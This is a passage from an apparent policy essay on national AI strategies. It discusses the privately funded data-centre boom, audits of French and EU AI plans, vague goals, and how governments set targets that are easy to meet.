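The plan could count as counterperformative if it had encouraged companies to move faster and so led them to build the models that prompted the new checks. That would require evidence that the plan sped up Anthropic's work on Mythos. Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google before the plan came out, so the simpler conclusion is that the promise failed for the most powerful models.

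### A boom that companies paid for

The data-centre boom, mainly the work of private firms, brought about a future that governments had described for years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI.

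Public spending explains little of the investment in AI. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while American private investment in AI in 2025 alone was $285.9 billion, 14 times as much, according to Stanford HAI. *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, by the French parliamentarian Antoine Valentin, compares an announced €109 billion of AI investment with the auditors' findings. The state's budget for the second phase of its strategy was about a hundredth of that sum.

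The timing also suggests that strategies were not the main cause of the boom. The White House published AI plans in 2016 and 2019 without setting off spending on this scale. The boom came once companies had models that many customers would pay for, and those companies needed data centres whatever the government wrote. Progress in AI therefore looks like a cause of both the boom and governments' recent promises.

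Strategies could still have had a large effect in dollars. If government policies and encouragement raised the five companies' commitments by only 1%, the increase would be $30 billion, more than the federal government's recorded AI spending over those twelve years. Faster permits for data centres, for example, might have raised commitments by that much, but nobody could detect a 1% effect in a boom of this size.

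Companies' expectations about one another may also be self-fulfilling. If Microsoft builds because it expects Amazon to build, and Amazon reasons the same way, expectations are driving the boom much as they drove the investors in the AI cluster example. But then companies' announcements to shareholders would matter more than national strategies. The $3 trillion is also a promise, and companies could still cut back if customers don't come.

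### The forecast that came true

AI has proved as disruptive as the early strategies said it would be. The French auditors criticise their government's AI policy, but write in the same report that few technological changes in history compare with AI. Xinhua reports that more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI by the end of 2025. An American administration that opposed AI regulation forced a company to withdraw a model because of what the model could do.

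This weakens readings that treated predictions of AI transforming society as hype alone. Officials in many countries may have made these predictions because they had good reason to believe them, though even a true claim can be hype by Bareis's definition. Claims that a particular country or bloc would lead the transformation have a much worse record, as the EU's experience shows.

### Why auditors find gaps

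Auditors have found similar problems in France and the EU. More than 20 bodies helped run the first phase of the French strategy, under a national coordinator whose staff consisted mainly of one deputy. Officials gradually stopped tracking their indicators, then launched the second phase without evaluating the first. The EU had no body to coordinate its AI projects, and it funded three separate projects to classify types of AI. It had not updated its investment targets since 2018 or made clear how much each member state should contribute.

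Many goals are also too vague to check. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, argue that many governments try to copy a general "AI stack" of computing power, chips, models and rules, when they should start from what their own industries already do well. A government that promises a stronger AI ecosystem can claim success after almost any outcome, whereas people can check whether it has kept a promise to halve the time its ports take to clear a container.

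Some of this vagueness is defensible. The European Commission rejected the auditors' demand for AI-specific performance targets partly because the technology changes quickly. The targets France announced in 2021 did not anticipate generative AI, and following them strictly would have meant ignoring it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed with the auditors that measurable targets are needed, but did not want them to create extra work for funding recipients.

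Audits are a poor guide to whether a strategy had any effect, because auditors mostly compare results with promises rather than with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a government promises 100 new AI laboratories and 60 open, when only 20 would have opened without the strategy. The strategy missed its target but caused 40 additional laboratories to open.

### Targets that governments expect to meet

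Governments choose their own targets, which biases the record in their favour. Suppose officials expect 50% of firms to use AI by a certain date whatever the government does, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If they set the target at 45%, they have about a 69% chance of meeting it with a strategy that has no effect. Many met targets could therefore mean only that officials set them cautiously.

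The later a government sets a target, the easier it is to choose a safe one. In 2024, France settled on four headline indicators for the second phase of its AI strategy, some with targets for 2025. Officials could already see roughly where the numbers were heading.

A fairer benchmark would be a forecast made outside the government before the strategy came out, or the existing trend. If Canadian business use of AI reaches 60% exactly on time, the government will have met its target, but adoption will have been slower than the earlier trend implied.
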